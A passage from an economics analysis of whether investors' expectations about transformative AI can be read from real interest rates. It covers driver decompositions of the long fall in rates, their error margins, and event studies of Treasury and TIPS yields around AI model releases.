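where *q* is the yearly chance that a family loses its fortune and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. The first two terms are familiar from the standard formula, with ρ now including the chance of losing the money. The last term arises because families have to rebuild lost fortunes out of their wages. The more capital matters relative to wages, the faster they must accumulate it, and they do so only for a higher return. With γ at 2 and *q* at 4.5%, an eight-point rise in capital's share adds about 0.7 points to the return.

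Moll and colleagues used this model to study the automation of routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share of income before depreciation rose from 34.5% to about 43%. In the model, the return on wealth rose from 6.5% to 7.2% and average wages fell by 1%. In a fuller version, where only some households can own risky businesses, the incomes of the top 0.1% rose by 55% and those of the poorer half fell by 5% to 10%. These are upper estimates because Moll and colleagues assumed that automation caused the entire fall in labour's share, while companies' growing power to raise prices may explain part of it.

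Automation affects the safe rate much less than the return on business capital. As capital becomes more important, its owners bear more risk and demand a larger premium over bonds, so the safe rate could move either way. In the paper's calculations, it rises slightly. Automation therefore cannot explain why Treasury yields fell, but it can help explain why returns on business capital held up as yields fell.

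The model leaves out the effect that Mian, Straub and Sufi emphasise. In the model, households with the same investment opportunities all save the same proportion of their total wealth, including the value of their future wages, so inequality among them does not change total saving. If the rich save a larger share, the inequality that automation creates would add to saving and pull rates back down.

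### Inequality as an effect of AI

AI could raise both productivity growth and income inequality, which push real interest rates in opposite directions. Auclert and colleagues estimate that a one-point fall in productivity growth raises the wealth American households want to hold, relative to GDP, by about 15%, and that the rise in inequality from 1970 to 2016 raised it by about 19%. If AI added a point to productivity growth but also increased inequality by as much as it rose over that period, households would want to hold slightly more wealth relative to GDP than before. Real rates might still rise, because faster growth also makes companies' future profits more valuable and so adds to asset supply, but they would rise by much less than the growth forecast alone implied.

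Expected inequality affects real rates differently from existing inequality. Business owners who expect AI to make them rich have a reason to save less now, while workers who fear for their wages save more, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Because owners hold most of the wealth, their response may outweigh the workers' and raise real rates until the owners receive the money and save much of it. Rates would then rise before falling, as in Caballero's account of an AI boom, and the thirty-year yield could stay almost unchanged.

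As with productivity growth, the date of a change in inequality is the best guide to how to treat it. An economist can subtract the effect of the shift of income towards the rich before late 2022, including what it will add as today's high earners age. The effect of any later shift should stay in the residual, since AI may have caused it. Bond prices also reflect how unequal investors expect incomes to become, which income statistics don't measure.

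## Adding up the drivers and reading what is left over

Economists can estimate the effect of each driver, add up the estimates and subtract the total from the actual change in the real rate to find the residual. Four well-known studies use this method, or something close to it, to account for the long fall in real rates. Their estimates differ for most of the drivers, and the two studies that stop before 2020 show how large the residual can be even without an effect from AI.

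### How a decomposition works

In the imaginary country, saving was 160 + 20*r* billion dollars, investment was 220 − 10*r* billion and the real rate was 2%. When the rate falls by one point, people save $20 billion less and firms invest $10 billion more, which closes a gap of $30 billion. So each $30 billion of extra saving or lost investment lowers the rate by one point.

Suppose longer lives add $30 billion to saving, cheaper machines cut investment by $15 billion, and the government borrows an extra $15 billion. Their effects on the rate are −1, −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points, for a total of −1. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.8%, the residual is −0.2 points.

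Nobody observes the numbers 20 and 10, which measure how strongly savers and firms respond to the interest rate. Rachel and Smith (2015), in *Secular drivers of the global real interest rate*, averaged ten older estimates for savers, which ranged from no response to a very strong one. The two numbers also determine how much of the fall in rates is attributed to each driver. World saving has stayed fairly stable as a share of output while real rates have fallen. Suppose saving in the imaginary country also stays at $200 billion while the rate falls from 2% to 1%. At the lower rate people would normally save $20 billion less and firms would invest $10 billion more, so other forces must have added $20 billion to saving and removed $10 billion from investment. The shift in saving then accounts for two-thirds of the fall. If savers' response were 10 and firms' response 20, the two shifts would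 still explain the whole fall, but the shift in saving would account for only one-third of it.

Auclert and colleagues apply the method to wealth instead of yearly saving. They estimate that a one-point fall in the average return raises the value of the assets available by about 20% and lowers the amount people want to hold by about 8%, which closes a gap of 28%. Between 1950 and 2024, asset demand outgrew asset supply by about 64%, measured in logarithms. Dividing 64 by 28 gives 2.3 points, the actual fall in the return. The two figures match by construction, because they inferred the 64% from that fall and from the growth in wealth. Their separate estimates for ageing, inequality and the other drivers do test the method, and these add up to 1.9 points.

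### Four decompositions compared

The four studies measure different rates. Rachel and Smith looked at long-term real yields across advanced and emerging economies. Rachel and Summers (2019), in *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*, and Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, studied the neutral rate (r\*) of the advanced economies as a single bloc. Auclert and colleagues used the average return on all US assets.

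The table gives each driver's effect in percentage points. A dash means there is no separate figure. The second column uses Auclert and colleagues' summary of Rachel and Summers's results.

| | Rachel and Smith | Rachel and Summers | Rachel | Auclert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980s–2015 | 1971–2019 | 1970–2025 | 1950–2024 |
| Slower growth | −1.0 | −1.71 | About −2 | −1.25 |
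| Ageing | −0.9 | −1.90 | Lowers r\* | −1.55 |
| Inequality | −0.45 | −0.54 | Left out | −0.92 |
| Foreign saving | −0.25 | – | Lowers r\* | −0.71 |
| Cheaper capital goods | −0.5 | – | – | – |
| Less public investment | −0.2 | – | – | – |
| Risk premium | −0.7 | – | About −1.5 | +0.31 |
| Government debt | – | +0.86 | About +1 | +0.16 |
| Public pensions and old-age health care | – | +2.27 | Raises r\* | +0.54 |
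| Companies' pricing power and labour's share of income | – | – | About +0.5 | +1.48 |
| Total from drivers | −4.0 | −1.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Actual change | −4.5 | About −3 | Not observed | −2.3 |
| Residual | −0.5 | About −2 | None | −0.4 |

Two of the figures for Rachel are approximations. Expected growth in income per person fell by about 1.4 points, and he says in the interview with Eberly and colleagues that each lost point of growth lowers r\* by about 1.5 points. He also assumes that the risk premium, the extra return on private assets over government bonds, rose from 3 to 4.5 points, and that nearly all of the rise came from a fall in the safe rate. Auclert and colleagues' figures come from the November 2025 version of their paper and differ slightly from those in the August conference version, where the growth in asset demand was 415% of GDP instead of 390%.

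Rachel and Smith include two small drivers that the other studies don't list separately. Machines have become cheaper relative to other goods, so a firm can equip a factory for less and needs to borrow less. Some firms buy more machines as a result, but Rachel and Smith judge that total spending on machines fell, which lowered the real rate by 0.5 points. Governments also cut back on roads and other public investment, which lowered it by another 0.2 points.

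Rachel calculates r\* from a model instead of measuring it, so his paper has no residual. The closest equivalent is the gap between his r\* of 0.6% and the actual long-term real yields of about 2% that he reports for the advanced economies. That gap depends on how well people in the model foresee events. In his preferred version, growth slowdowns and other shocks surprise them, and r\* is 0.6%. It would be 1.2% if they had known the whole future in 1970, and 1.5% if the economy adjusted instantly to each change. The unexplained part of the yield is therefore about 1.4, 0.8 or 0.5 percentage points. If all of it were attributed to AI, the bound on yields would imply at least a 13% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years in the first case and at least 5% in the third.

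### Why the residual is not an AI signal

Rachel and Smith's data end in 2015 and Rachel and Summers's in 2019, before AI attracted much attention from investors. Their residuals are half a point and about two points, so residuals of that size can arise without AI. All three measured residuals are negative, meaning that rates fell by more than the drivers can explain. In the standard model, AI expectations would instead leave rates higher than the drivers predict.

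A small residual is not much more informative than a large one, because economists chose the drivers while looking for the causes of a fall. All seven of Rachel and Smith's drivers lower the real rate, and together they explain 4 of the 4.5 points. Four years later, Rachel and Summers estimated that government debt, public pensions and old-age health care had raised real rates by about three points. If we added those three points to Rachel and Smith's account, the drivers would explain only about one point, and the residual would grow from half a point to about 3.5. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover different countries and years. Rachel and Summers similarly conclude that without government support, the neutral rate might have fallen by as much as seven points. The observed fall was about three points, according to the World Economic Forum's *These measures stopped interest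 rates from falling even further* (2019).

Rachel and Smith's list of drivers explained nearly 90% of the fall in real rates, but it did not help them foresee that the fall was about to end. In 2015 they expected the global neutral rate to settle at 1% or slightly below, because most of the drivers looked likely to persist. The ten-year TIPS yield is now 2.91%. Some of the difference is term premium, and they could not have known about the pandemic or the borrowing that followed.

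Economists can also choose among very different estimates of each driver. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from Auclert and colleagues' paper and the three similar studies that they compare it with:

| Driver | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | −3.66 | −0.72 |
| Productivity growth | −1.90 | −1.25 |
| Inequality | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Government debt | +0.16 | +2.11 |
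| Pricing power and labour's share | −0.96 | +1.48 |

Adding the lowest figure in every row gives a 7.3-point fall in the real rate from these five drivers, while adding the highest gives a 1.1-point rise. The studies cover different periods, and no careful researcher would add them this way. But a researcher with a preferred answer could choose figures that give a total between those extremes and leave the residual they want.

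In the last row, the studies disagree even about the sign of the effect. When companies gain the power to raise their prices, they produce less and need fewer machines, so they borrow less and the real rate falls. But their shares also become more valuable, and the rate has to rise for people to hold the extra wealth. Auclert and colleagues count both effects and find that the second is larger. They attribute the negative estimates mainly to models that leave out the value of future profits. Including it seems right, since shares in profitable companies are a large part of what people own.

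The risk premium has a different weakness. Economists measure it as the return on private assets minus the yield on government bonds, so the measurement includes the interest rate they want to explain. If AI expectations raised Treasury yields by one percentage point before affecting companies' reported profits, the measured premium would fall by one point. A decomposition would then attribute the whole rise in yields to investors demanding less compensation for risk.

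### Why the order of the drivers matters

The effect of one driver can depend on the others. A simple formula in Rachel's paper implies that extra government debt worth 50% of GDP would have raised r\* by about 0.63 percentage points in the economy of 1970. He expects that by 2050 wealth will be nearly twice as large relative to GDP, and that savers and borrowers will respond more strongly to interest rates. In that economy, the same formula gives a rise of only 0.2 points. In his full model, r\* also becomes less sensitive to debt.

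An economist who adds debt to her calculation before the other drivers will therefore attribute about 0.6 points to it, while one who adds it last will attribute 0.2. Neither figure is wrong, because the remaining 0.4 points belong to debt and the other drivers jointly. Rachel reports such joint effects separately, and they have grown large. Auclert and colleagues note that the change in asset supply can't be divided unambiguously among the drivers, so they average over a gradual shift in all of them at once. For asset demand, they estimate each driver separately and add the results, which leaves out the joint effects.

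The start date also affects the estimates. Auclert and colleagues begin in 1950, when the United States still had heavy debts from the Second World War. Largely for that reason, they find that government debt added only 0.16 points, much less than other studies find. A study that begins in the 1970s captures almost the whole rise in debt.

### Drivers that carry AI's own effect

Subtracting expected growth can remove part of AI's effect on real rates, and subtracting several drivers can remove all of it. In Rachel's AI boom scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.75 points for a decade and by 0.25 points after that. Companies also gain some power to raise prices, and labour's share of income falls by up to 1.1 points as machines take over more tasks. Together these changes raise r\* by just over one point within several years.

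Suppose all this happens, and in 2036 an economist measures growth, prices and labour's share and enters them into Rachel's model. The model will predict the whole rise in r\*, leaving a residual of zero. The economist might then report that AI had no effect, even though it caused the rise.

Economists may already be making smaller versions of this mistake. A policymaker quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) has raised a long-run estimate of r\* because of higher productivity, and subtracting that productivity growth would also remove any part of it that reflects AI. The amount is probably small so far, because the International Monetary Fund was not forecasting a boom, although bond investors may expect something different. The Fund's five-year-ahead growth forecast for advanced economies, which Rachel uses to measure expected growth, fell from about 3% in the early 1990s to 1.6% in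 the latest edition he cites.

When AI affects several drivers in opposite directions, subtracting only some of them can reverse the sign of AI's estimated effect. Suppose AI raises expected growth, which adds 1 percentage point to the real rate, and makes investors anxious enough to buy more safe bonds, which lowers it by 0.4 points. The true effect is +0.6 points, but subtracting only the growth driver leaves −0.4.

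| What she subtracts | Residual |
|---|---|
| Neither driver | +0.6 |
| Growth only | −0.4 |
| Demand for safe assets only | +1.0 |
| Both | 0 |

Government debt raises the same problem as growth and inequality. If US debt stood at 100% of GDP and AI added a point to growth every year for ten years, the same debt would be about 90% of GDP. If each point of debt relative to GDP raises the real rate by 1 to 4 basis points, this would lower the rate by 0.1 to 0.4 points. An economist who subtracted the effect of the lower debt ratio would miss that AI had caused it.

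The best remedy is to subtract only the path that forecasters expected for each driver before late 2022, as with ageing. But the residual then includes the effects of every other surprise since 2022, such as new tax cuts and wars. An analyst could subtract the effects of a tax cut that clearly had nothing to do with AI, but many changes have mixed causes. Neither choice is perfect, because updating the drivers with later data removes part of the AI effect, while freezing them leaves that effect mixed with the other surprises.

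Rachel's main projection comes close to this remedy, since it includes only forces that economists emphasised before the pandemic. Besides AI, his possible explanations for the gap between 0.6% and 2% include heavier public borrowing and a loss of faith in government bonds after the recent inflation. He estimates that the loss of faith could raise r\* by as much as AI could, and much faster. This speed makes it a better explanation than AI for the two-point jump in the thirty-year real yield during 2022, although long yields could also rise before an AI boom if investors suddenly came to expect one.

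### A decline that may be centuries old

These decompositions assume that the high rates of the 1980s were normal and that the fall from them needs explaining. But Rachel and Smith point out that the 1980s were a historic peak, and that real rates soon after the Second World War were about as low as in 2015. The economist Barry Eichengreen has called the fall since the 1980s a "reversion to the mean".

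Rogoff and his co-authors Rossi and Schmelzing argue from their historical data that real rates have been drifting down for centuries and that departures from this trend eventually fade. To see what difference this makes, suppose the trend stood at 2% in 1985 and falls by 1.5 basis points a year. If the actual rate fell from 5% in 1985 to 0.5% in 2015, the 4.5-point fall has three parts:

- 0.45 points come from the trend itself.
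- 3 points come from the end of an unusually high period.
- 1.05 points come from the rate dropping below the trend.

An economist who accepts this account has to explain why rates were so high in the 1980s and why they later fell below the trend, but she has much less need for a long list of forces that have lowered rates since. She would also expect rates that were below the trend in 2020 to recover without AI. However, she might think today's ten-year real yield is high for its time, even though it is low compared with the 1980s.

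The trend describes what happened without giving a cause, so it cannot fully replace the drivers. Part of it may also reflect a falling risk of government default, which would have lowered measured rates even if the safe rate had not changed. Subtracting the trend as though it were another driver therefore seems unwise, but the trend is a good reason to check whether a conclusion about AI still holds when the starting point changes.

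### How large an AI effect could go unnoticed

Suppose an economist corrects all these problems. She has five drivers, their errors are independent of one another, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That is generous, given the range of published estimates. To find the standard error of the total, she squares each error, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(5 × 0.3²) = 0.67 points

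The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 1.3 points. Even if AI had no effect, the thirty-year real yield could plausibly be 1.3 points above or below the level her drivers predict.

Under the bound on yields, AI expectations could raise that yield by 1.3 points only if investors saw at least a 33% chance of an extreme outcome. The decomposition might therefore show nothing unusual even if investors saw a one-in-three chance that AI will bring explosive growth or human extinction within thirty years. A mild boom would affect yields less, so investors could think it even more likely and the decomposition still might not show it.

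The true limit is probably higher than 33%. An effect of exactly 1.3 points would exceed the margin only half the time, because errors in the drivers are as likely to reduce the measured effect as to increase it. An 80% chance of detection would require an effect of about 1.9 points, which corresponds to a probability of 43%.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. All five estimates rely on the same assumptions about how savers and firms respond to interest rates, so a mistake in those assumptions affects all of them. If the errors for drivers that push the rate in the same direction have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows to 2.3 points and the hidden probability to about 50%. Errors for drivers that push in opposite directions would partly cancel, which is another reason to include forces that raise rates, such as government debt.

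### What would shrink the margin

Better research on a single driver would help little. Halving only the error in the economist's estimate for ageing would reduce the margin from 1.3 to 1.2 points. Halving all five errors would reduce it to about 0.66 points and the hidden probability to 18%.

Using a shorter period is an easier way to reduce the errors, because slow drivers have less time to affect rates. The survey estimate of r\* rose by one percentage point over the five years to 2025. By the estimates already given, government debt contributed between +0.2 and +0.8 points, ageing between −0.06 and −0.36, and inequality a little under −0.1. Together they leave between 0.4 and 1.3 points of the rise unexplained.

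That residual is positive, which is what AI expectations would produce in the standard model. But it also includes the effects of the fall in the convenience yield, weaker demand for reserves and the recovery from the pandemic slump, which alone could account for most of the residual. None of these effects is easy to quantify.

Over so short a period, the main source of error is measuring r\*. Del Negro and co-authors' estimate of its rise in the United States between 2019 and 2024 has a standard error of nearly 0.5 points. Even if all five drivers had errors of only 0.15 points, this would bring the margin back up to about 1.15 points, enough to hide the effect of a 29% chance of transformative AI. The economist could use the thirty-year TIPS yield instead of estimating r\*, but she would then have to estimate changes in the term and liquidity premiums, which is no easier.

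A researcher can reduce the errors much further by shortening the period to a few days. Ageing and inequality barely change in that time, so she no longer needs to estimate their effects. Government borrowing and central bank policy can still surprise investors, but announcements of both usually have a known date and often a known hour.

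## Testing for AI expectations with yield changes around AI news

An event study measures how far prices move in a short window around news whose date is known. Ageing lowers the real rate by less than a tenth of a basis point in three trading days, even at the faster of the two paces estimated for 2020 to 2025. The ten-year Treasury yield typically moves by about 6 basis points in a day, judging by the figures Christensen and Rudebusch report for the same years. The main task is therefore to separate the effect of AI news from the effects of inflation reports, budget votes and central bankers' speeches.

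Averaging over many announcements removes most of the effect of unrelated news. If that news is as likely to raise yields as to lower them, its effects tend to cancel out as the number of announcements grows, leaving the response to AI. The result depends on which dates the researcher picks, how many days she counts around each one, and how she decides whether the remaining movement is too large to be due to chance.

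### Choosing the dates

Andrews and Farboodi used the release dates of flagship models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These four companies' models were the most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, with one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. They preferred releases to events such as earnings announcements, which are more directly about companies' finances.

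Other economists use different lists. The first draft of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered only 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) counts those from DeepSeek and Meta among its 29 "frontier" releases and adds 36 from other companies.

Studies can disagree on the date of a single release. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, citing the release notes for the Gemini app. Christensen and Rudebusch move it to 11 December 2024, the date in Google's changelog for developers. Both papers date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses 28 March.

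### Choosing the window

Investors often learn about a model before its release. The testing organisation METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release. On one prediction market, the odds on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the launch. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use windows of 31 or 61 trading days centred on each release.

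Longer windows include more unrelated news. If daily changes are independent, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of days. At 6 basis points a day, chance alone moves the yield by about 10 basis points over 3 days, 33 over 31 days and 47 over 61 days. Averaging over 30 separate releases divides these figures by about 5.5. To stand out from chance, an average fall would need to be about twice the resulting figure, which is 4 basis points for the three-day window, 12 for the 31-day window and 17 for the 61-day window. The longest window is better only if it captures more than four times as much of the response to AI as the shortest.

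The choice of event date matters less with long windows, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash has two possible dates, and the 61-day windows around them share nearly half their days, while the three-day windows share none.

### Separating releases that crowd together

Thirty windows of 61 days contain 1,830 days, but the period has only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls inside more than two windows. A simple average would count the same fall in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by adopting a regression from Björkegren, in which each day's change in the yield is

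change on day *t* = sum, over nearby releases, of α(days since that release) + noise

The regression has one α for each position in the window, from 30 days before a release to 30 days after. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The regression treats the change on 27 February as α(0) for GPT-4.5 plus α(3) for Claude, plus the terms for other releases nearby. It finds the α values that best fit all the days together, and the sum of those values is the total change over the window.

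This assumes that every release moves yields in the same pattern and that the effects of separate releases can be added together. If GPT-5 mattered far more to investors than GPT-4.1, the estimates will mix their effects in proportions that are hard to interpret.

### Judging whether the fall is luck

With so few releases, standard formulas for statistical significance are unreliable, so Andrews and Farboodi compare the real dates with placebo dates. They draw 30 random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year, and run the same regression. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how large a fall can occur by chance. If 100 of the 5,000 random sets produce a bigger fall than the real dates, the probability of a fall that large by chance is about 2%. Allowing for equally unusual rises doubles the p-value to about 4%.

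This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if companies rush out models in response to rivals. A second test keeps the real dates and shifts the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for any pattern in the releases, including clustering, but assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period. Because it needs 199 trading days of data after each release, it covers only the 22 releases before 8 July 2025.

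Andrews and Farboodi also examine ordinary Treasuries and TIPS at several maturities, with twelve yields in their main table. If twelve independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%. Yields move together, so the actual chance is smaller, but the tests still need a correction. Andrews and Farboodi compare the largest change among all the yields with the largest change in each placebo run, which gives one p-value for the whole set.

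### What happened around 30 releases

Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release and the days just after it, and it was larger for longer bonds. These are the p-values:

| Placebo method | Days on each side | Ten-year Treasury | Ten-year TIPS | All yields, corrected |
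|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.080 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.150 |

The evidence is good for the shorter window but weak for the longer one, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer. Testing both windows also requires a correction, and they suggest doubling the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 with random dates and 0.16 with shifted yields. Together, the 30 releases provide suggestive but not conclusive evidence that yields fell.

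It is also odd that yields kept falling around AI releases for three years. Investors who noticed the pattern could have bought bonds before each release, which would have lowered yields earlier and eliminated the fall around the release. As Björkegren points out, the pattern could last only if releases kept surprising investors in the same direction.

### Releases that brought forecasts forward

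Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They classed a release as "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier over the 15 trading days on each side of it, and "slower" if the forecast moved later. This gave 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

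Yields fell around the faster releases and hardly changed around the slower ones. With 15 days on each side of a release, the corrected p-value for the faster group is 0.007 using random dates and 0.030 using shifted yields. With 30 days, the p-values are 0.040 and 0.120. No p-value for the slower group is close to significant. Across all 30 releases, bigger moves towards an early arrival tended to come with bigger falls in yields. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation was 0.61 in the 31-day windows and 0.22 in the 61-day windows.

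If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. But that probability had been above 95% since autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so these averages come almost entirely from the first few releases.

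The split survives many checks:

- The fall around faster releases keeps its direction when they drop any one, two or three dates. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which shook the bond market. With two or three dates missing, though, some combinations make the result insignificant.
- It remains significant at longer maturities after they control for surprises in economic data, expected stock volatility and the tone of the news.
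- It also remains significant at long maturities when the placebo dates come from Fed meetings, technology conferences, inflation, jobs and retail reports, or Treasury auctions.
- It has the same direction in each of three periods: up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

These checks make it unlikely that a single unusual event explains the result. They do less to rule out the possibility that forecasters and bond investors were both reacting to something else during those weeks. Björkegren used a longer list of releases and found no meaningful difference between those that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back.

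### The fall in expected growth that this would imply

To estimate what change in beliefs could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi look at real interest rates for the period ten to twenty years ahead. More uncertainty about growth would lower the later rates more than the earlier ones, but all of them fell by about the same amount, 0.098 percentage points per release. In the standard formula with γ at 2, expected annual growth would have to fall by half as much, or 0.049 points, to produce this change. A fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance could also produce it.

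Multiplied by 30 releases, the cut in expected growth comes to 1.47 points, which would remove most of an ordinary 2% growth rate, and the fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome comes to 2.93 points. A probability can't drop below zero, so unless other news reversed some of these falls, investors would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.93% or more at the start, which is at least 59% over thirty years. The thirty-year real yield was about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so this would imply a yield of around −1.3% without AI, which is hard to believe.

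News between releases may have raised expectations again. But the size of these numbers is a good reason to doubt that the standard model explains the fall. Andrews and Farboodi turn to models in which good news about AI makes investors want more bonds.

### Models that anyone can download

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the weights of their best models secret. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Other companies, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, publish theirs, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones between November 2022 and August 2025, using the 15 trading days before and after each release.

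The thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The thirty-year TIPS yield fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones. When all 47 releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

The gap between the two groups is more reliable than the rise around open releases. The gap persists when he shortens the window to five days on each side or lengthens it to 30, and when he leaves out pairs of releases, though it is not statistically significant in some of these tests. In several tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. His confidence intervals are also slightly too narrow. In his simulations, the 95% intervals contain the true value only 91% to 92% of the time.

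The windows also cover most of the study period. The 47 windows of 31 days each add up to about twice the number of trading days in the period, leaving few days outside them for comparison.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so if yields responded only to progress in AI, they should move in the same direction for both. Björkegren checked whether the difference in yield movements could be explained by a model's score, its distance from the best model of the day, or, among the open models, whether a Chinese company made it. None of these explained it consistently. Investors may care about who will profit from AI. Open models let many more firms build their own systems, which could require more borrowing. The two sets of dates may also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

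Andrews and Farboodi responded by adding 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their own list. Yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less significant. The fall therefore seems to depend partly on which companies' releases an economist counts as AI news.

### The puzzle of the Federal Reserve's meetings

Event windows can show when yields moved without showing why. Hillenbrand (2025), in *The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates*, added up the changes in Treasury yields during the three days around each meeting of the Fed's policy committee. The committee meets about eight times a year, so these windows cover only about a tenth of trading days, yet the whole decline in yields between 1989 and 2021 happened within them. Movements on other days cancelled out over time.

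This is surprising because ageing and the other slow drivers act continuously, not just around Fed meetings. *A surprising pattern is hidden behind the trend in long-term interest rates*, from Sweden's central bank, finds that 2.8 percentage points of the decline came on the day of the meeting, 2.5 the day before and 2 the day after. An announcement can hardly cause a fall the day before unless investors anticipate it. After 2005, most of the decline came around the meetings at which the Fed publishes its officials' economic forecasts. A Bank for International Settlements paper, *Monetary policy and the secular decline in long-term interest rates*, attributes almost 70% of the average decline across advanced economies to the days around the Fed's meetings, and very little to those around other central banks' meetings.

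Hillenbrand's explanation is that the Fed gives investors guidance about long-run interest rates. On this view, the older forces caused the decline, but investors updated their beliefs when the Fed drew attention to those forces. If so, investors might also update their beliefs about AI when the Fed meets, and an economist who looks only at AI release dates would miss the resulting change in yields.

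### Whether AI news raised r\* after 2020

Christensen and Rudebusch applied Hillenbrand's method to the rise in r\*. They added up the changes in the four daily bond-price estimates of r\* over the three days around each of 26 AI releases, 52 pieces of news about government borrowing and every Fed meeting. The AI releases follow Andrews and Farboodi's list up to September 2025. The table shows the change in basis points from each estimate's lowest point, in 2020 or 2021, to the end of September 2025.

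| Model | All days | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS-only | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS-only with liquidity | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

AI news did not raise r\* in any of the four models. The daily fall in r\* during the AI windows is significant at the 10% level in three models, but at the 5% level in only one. These significance levels are not corrected for testing several series. The falls are spread fairly evenly over the releases.

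The older pattern around Fed meetings also broke down after 2019. From July 1997 to the end of 2019, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about 3.6 percentage points in the Fed windows and by only about half a point on all other days. From 2020 to September 2025, it fell by about 1.4 points in the Fed windows but rose by about 3.6 points on other days. Investors therefore do not seem to have waited for Fed meetings to react to good news about AI.

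Since r\* fell by an average of 28 basis points over all three kinds of window combined, it must have risen by about 144 basis points on the remaining days, assuming no day belongs to more than one kind. The method rules out some explanations for the rise but doesn't identify its cause. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and say that their sample may be too short, their list of events wrong or their estimates of r\* imprecise.

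The ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.98 basis points a day around Fed meetings and 1.32 around AI releases, and the two results are about equally statistically significant. Economists do not understand why yields fell that much around Fed meetings while rates were rising overall, which weakens the evidence that AI caused the similar fall around AI releases.

Much of the fall around AI releases also came from bond premiums. The real rate for years six to ten fell by a total of about 63 basis points in the AI windows. On average, the four models attribute 28 basis points of that fall to r\*. The rest is a lower term or liquidity premium. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* finds a similar split using a Federal Reserve model, with lower term premiums explaining about half the fall in long-term yields around releases.

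### Short windows against long ones

The reason for using a three-day window is that investors have a financial incentive to work out quickly what a new model means. Christensen and Rudebusch argue that longer windows may pick up unrelated news, which could bias the result in either direction, and that Andrews and Farboodi's controls for such news may be incomplete.

Measuring the same few releases over different periods helps to judge this. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post in The Two Cents newsletter by the economists Kung, Lustig and Paron, reports the fall in yields around 17 releases over both three and fifteen days. The table compares it with the other studies. The last column gives the typical size of the average change that chance would produce, assuming yields typically move 6 basis points a day and the periods around releases don't overlap.

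| Study | Releases | Days in window | Fall in ten-year yield (basis points) | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Two Cents | 17 | 3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| The Two Cents | 17 | 15 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Björkegren, closed models | 24 | 31 | 19.5 | 6.8 |
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 | 61 | Over 10 at some maturities | 8.6 |

In the newsletter's figures, nearly three-quarters of the fifteen-day fall in yields happened within three days. Adding the other twelve days raised the measured effect by 2.4 basis points but more than doubled the noise. By contrast, the fall Björkegren measures is five times as large as Christensen and Rudebusch's, and it began about seven trading days before the release. The three-day studies miss most of the effect if leaks explain this difference, but the long windows exaggerate the effect if unrelated news does.

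Yields fall around these companies' releases in both kinds of window, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Estimates range from about 4 to about 20 basis points per release.

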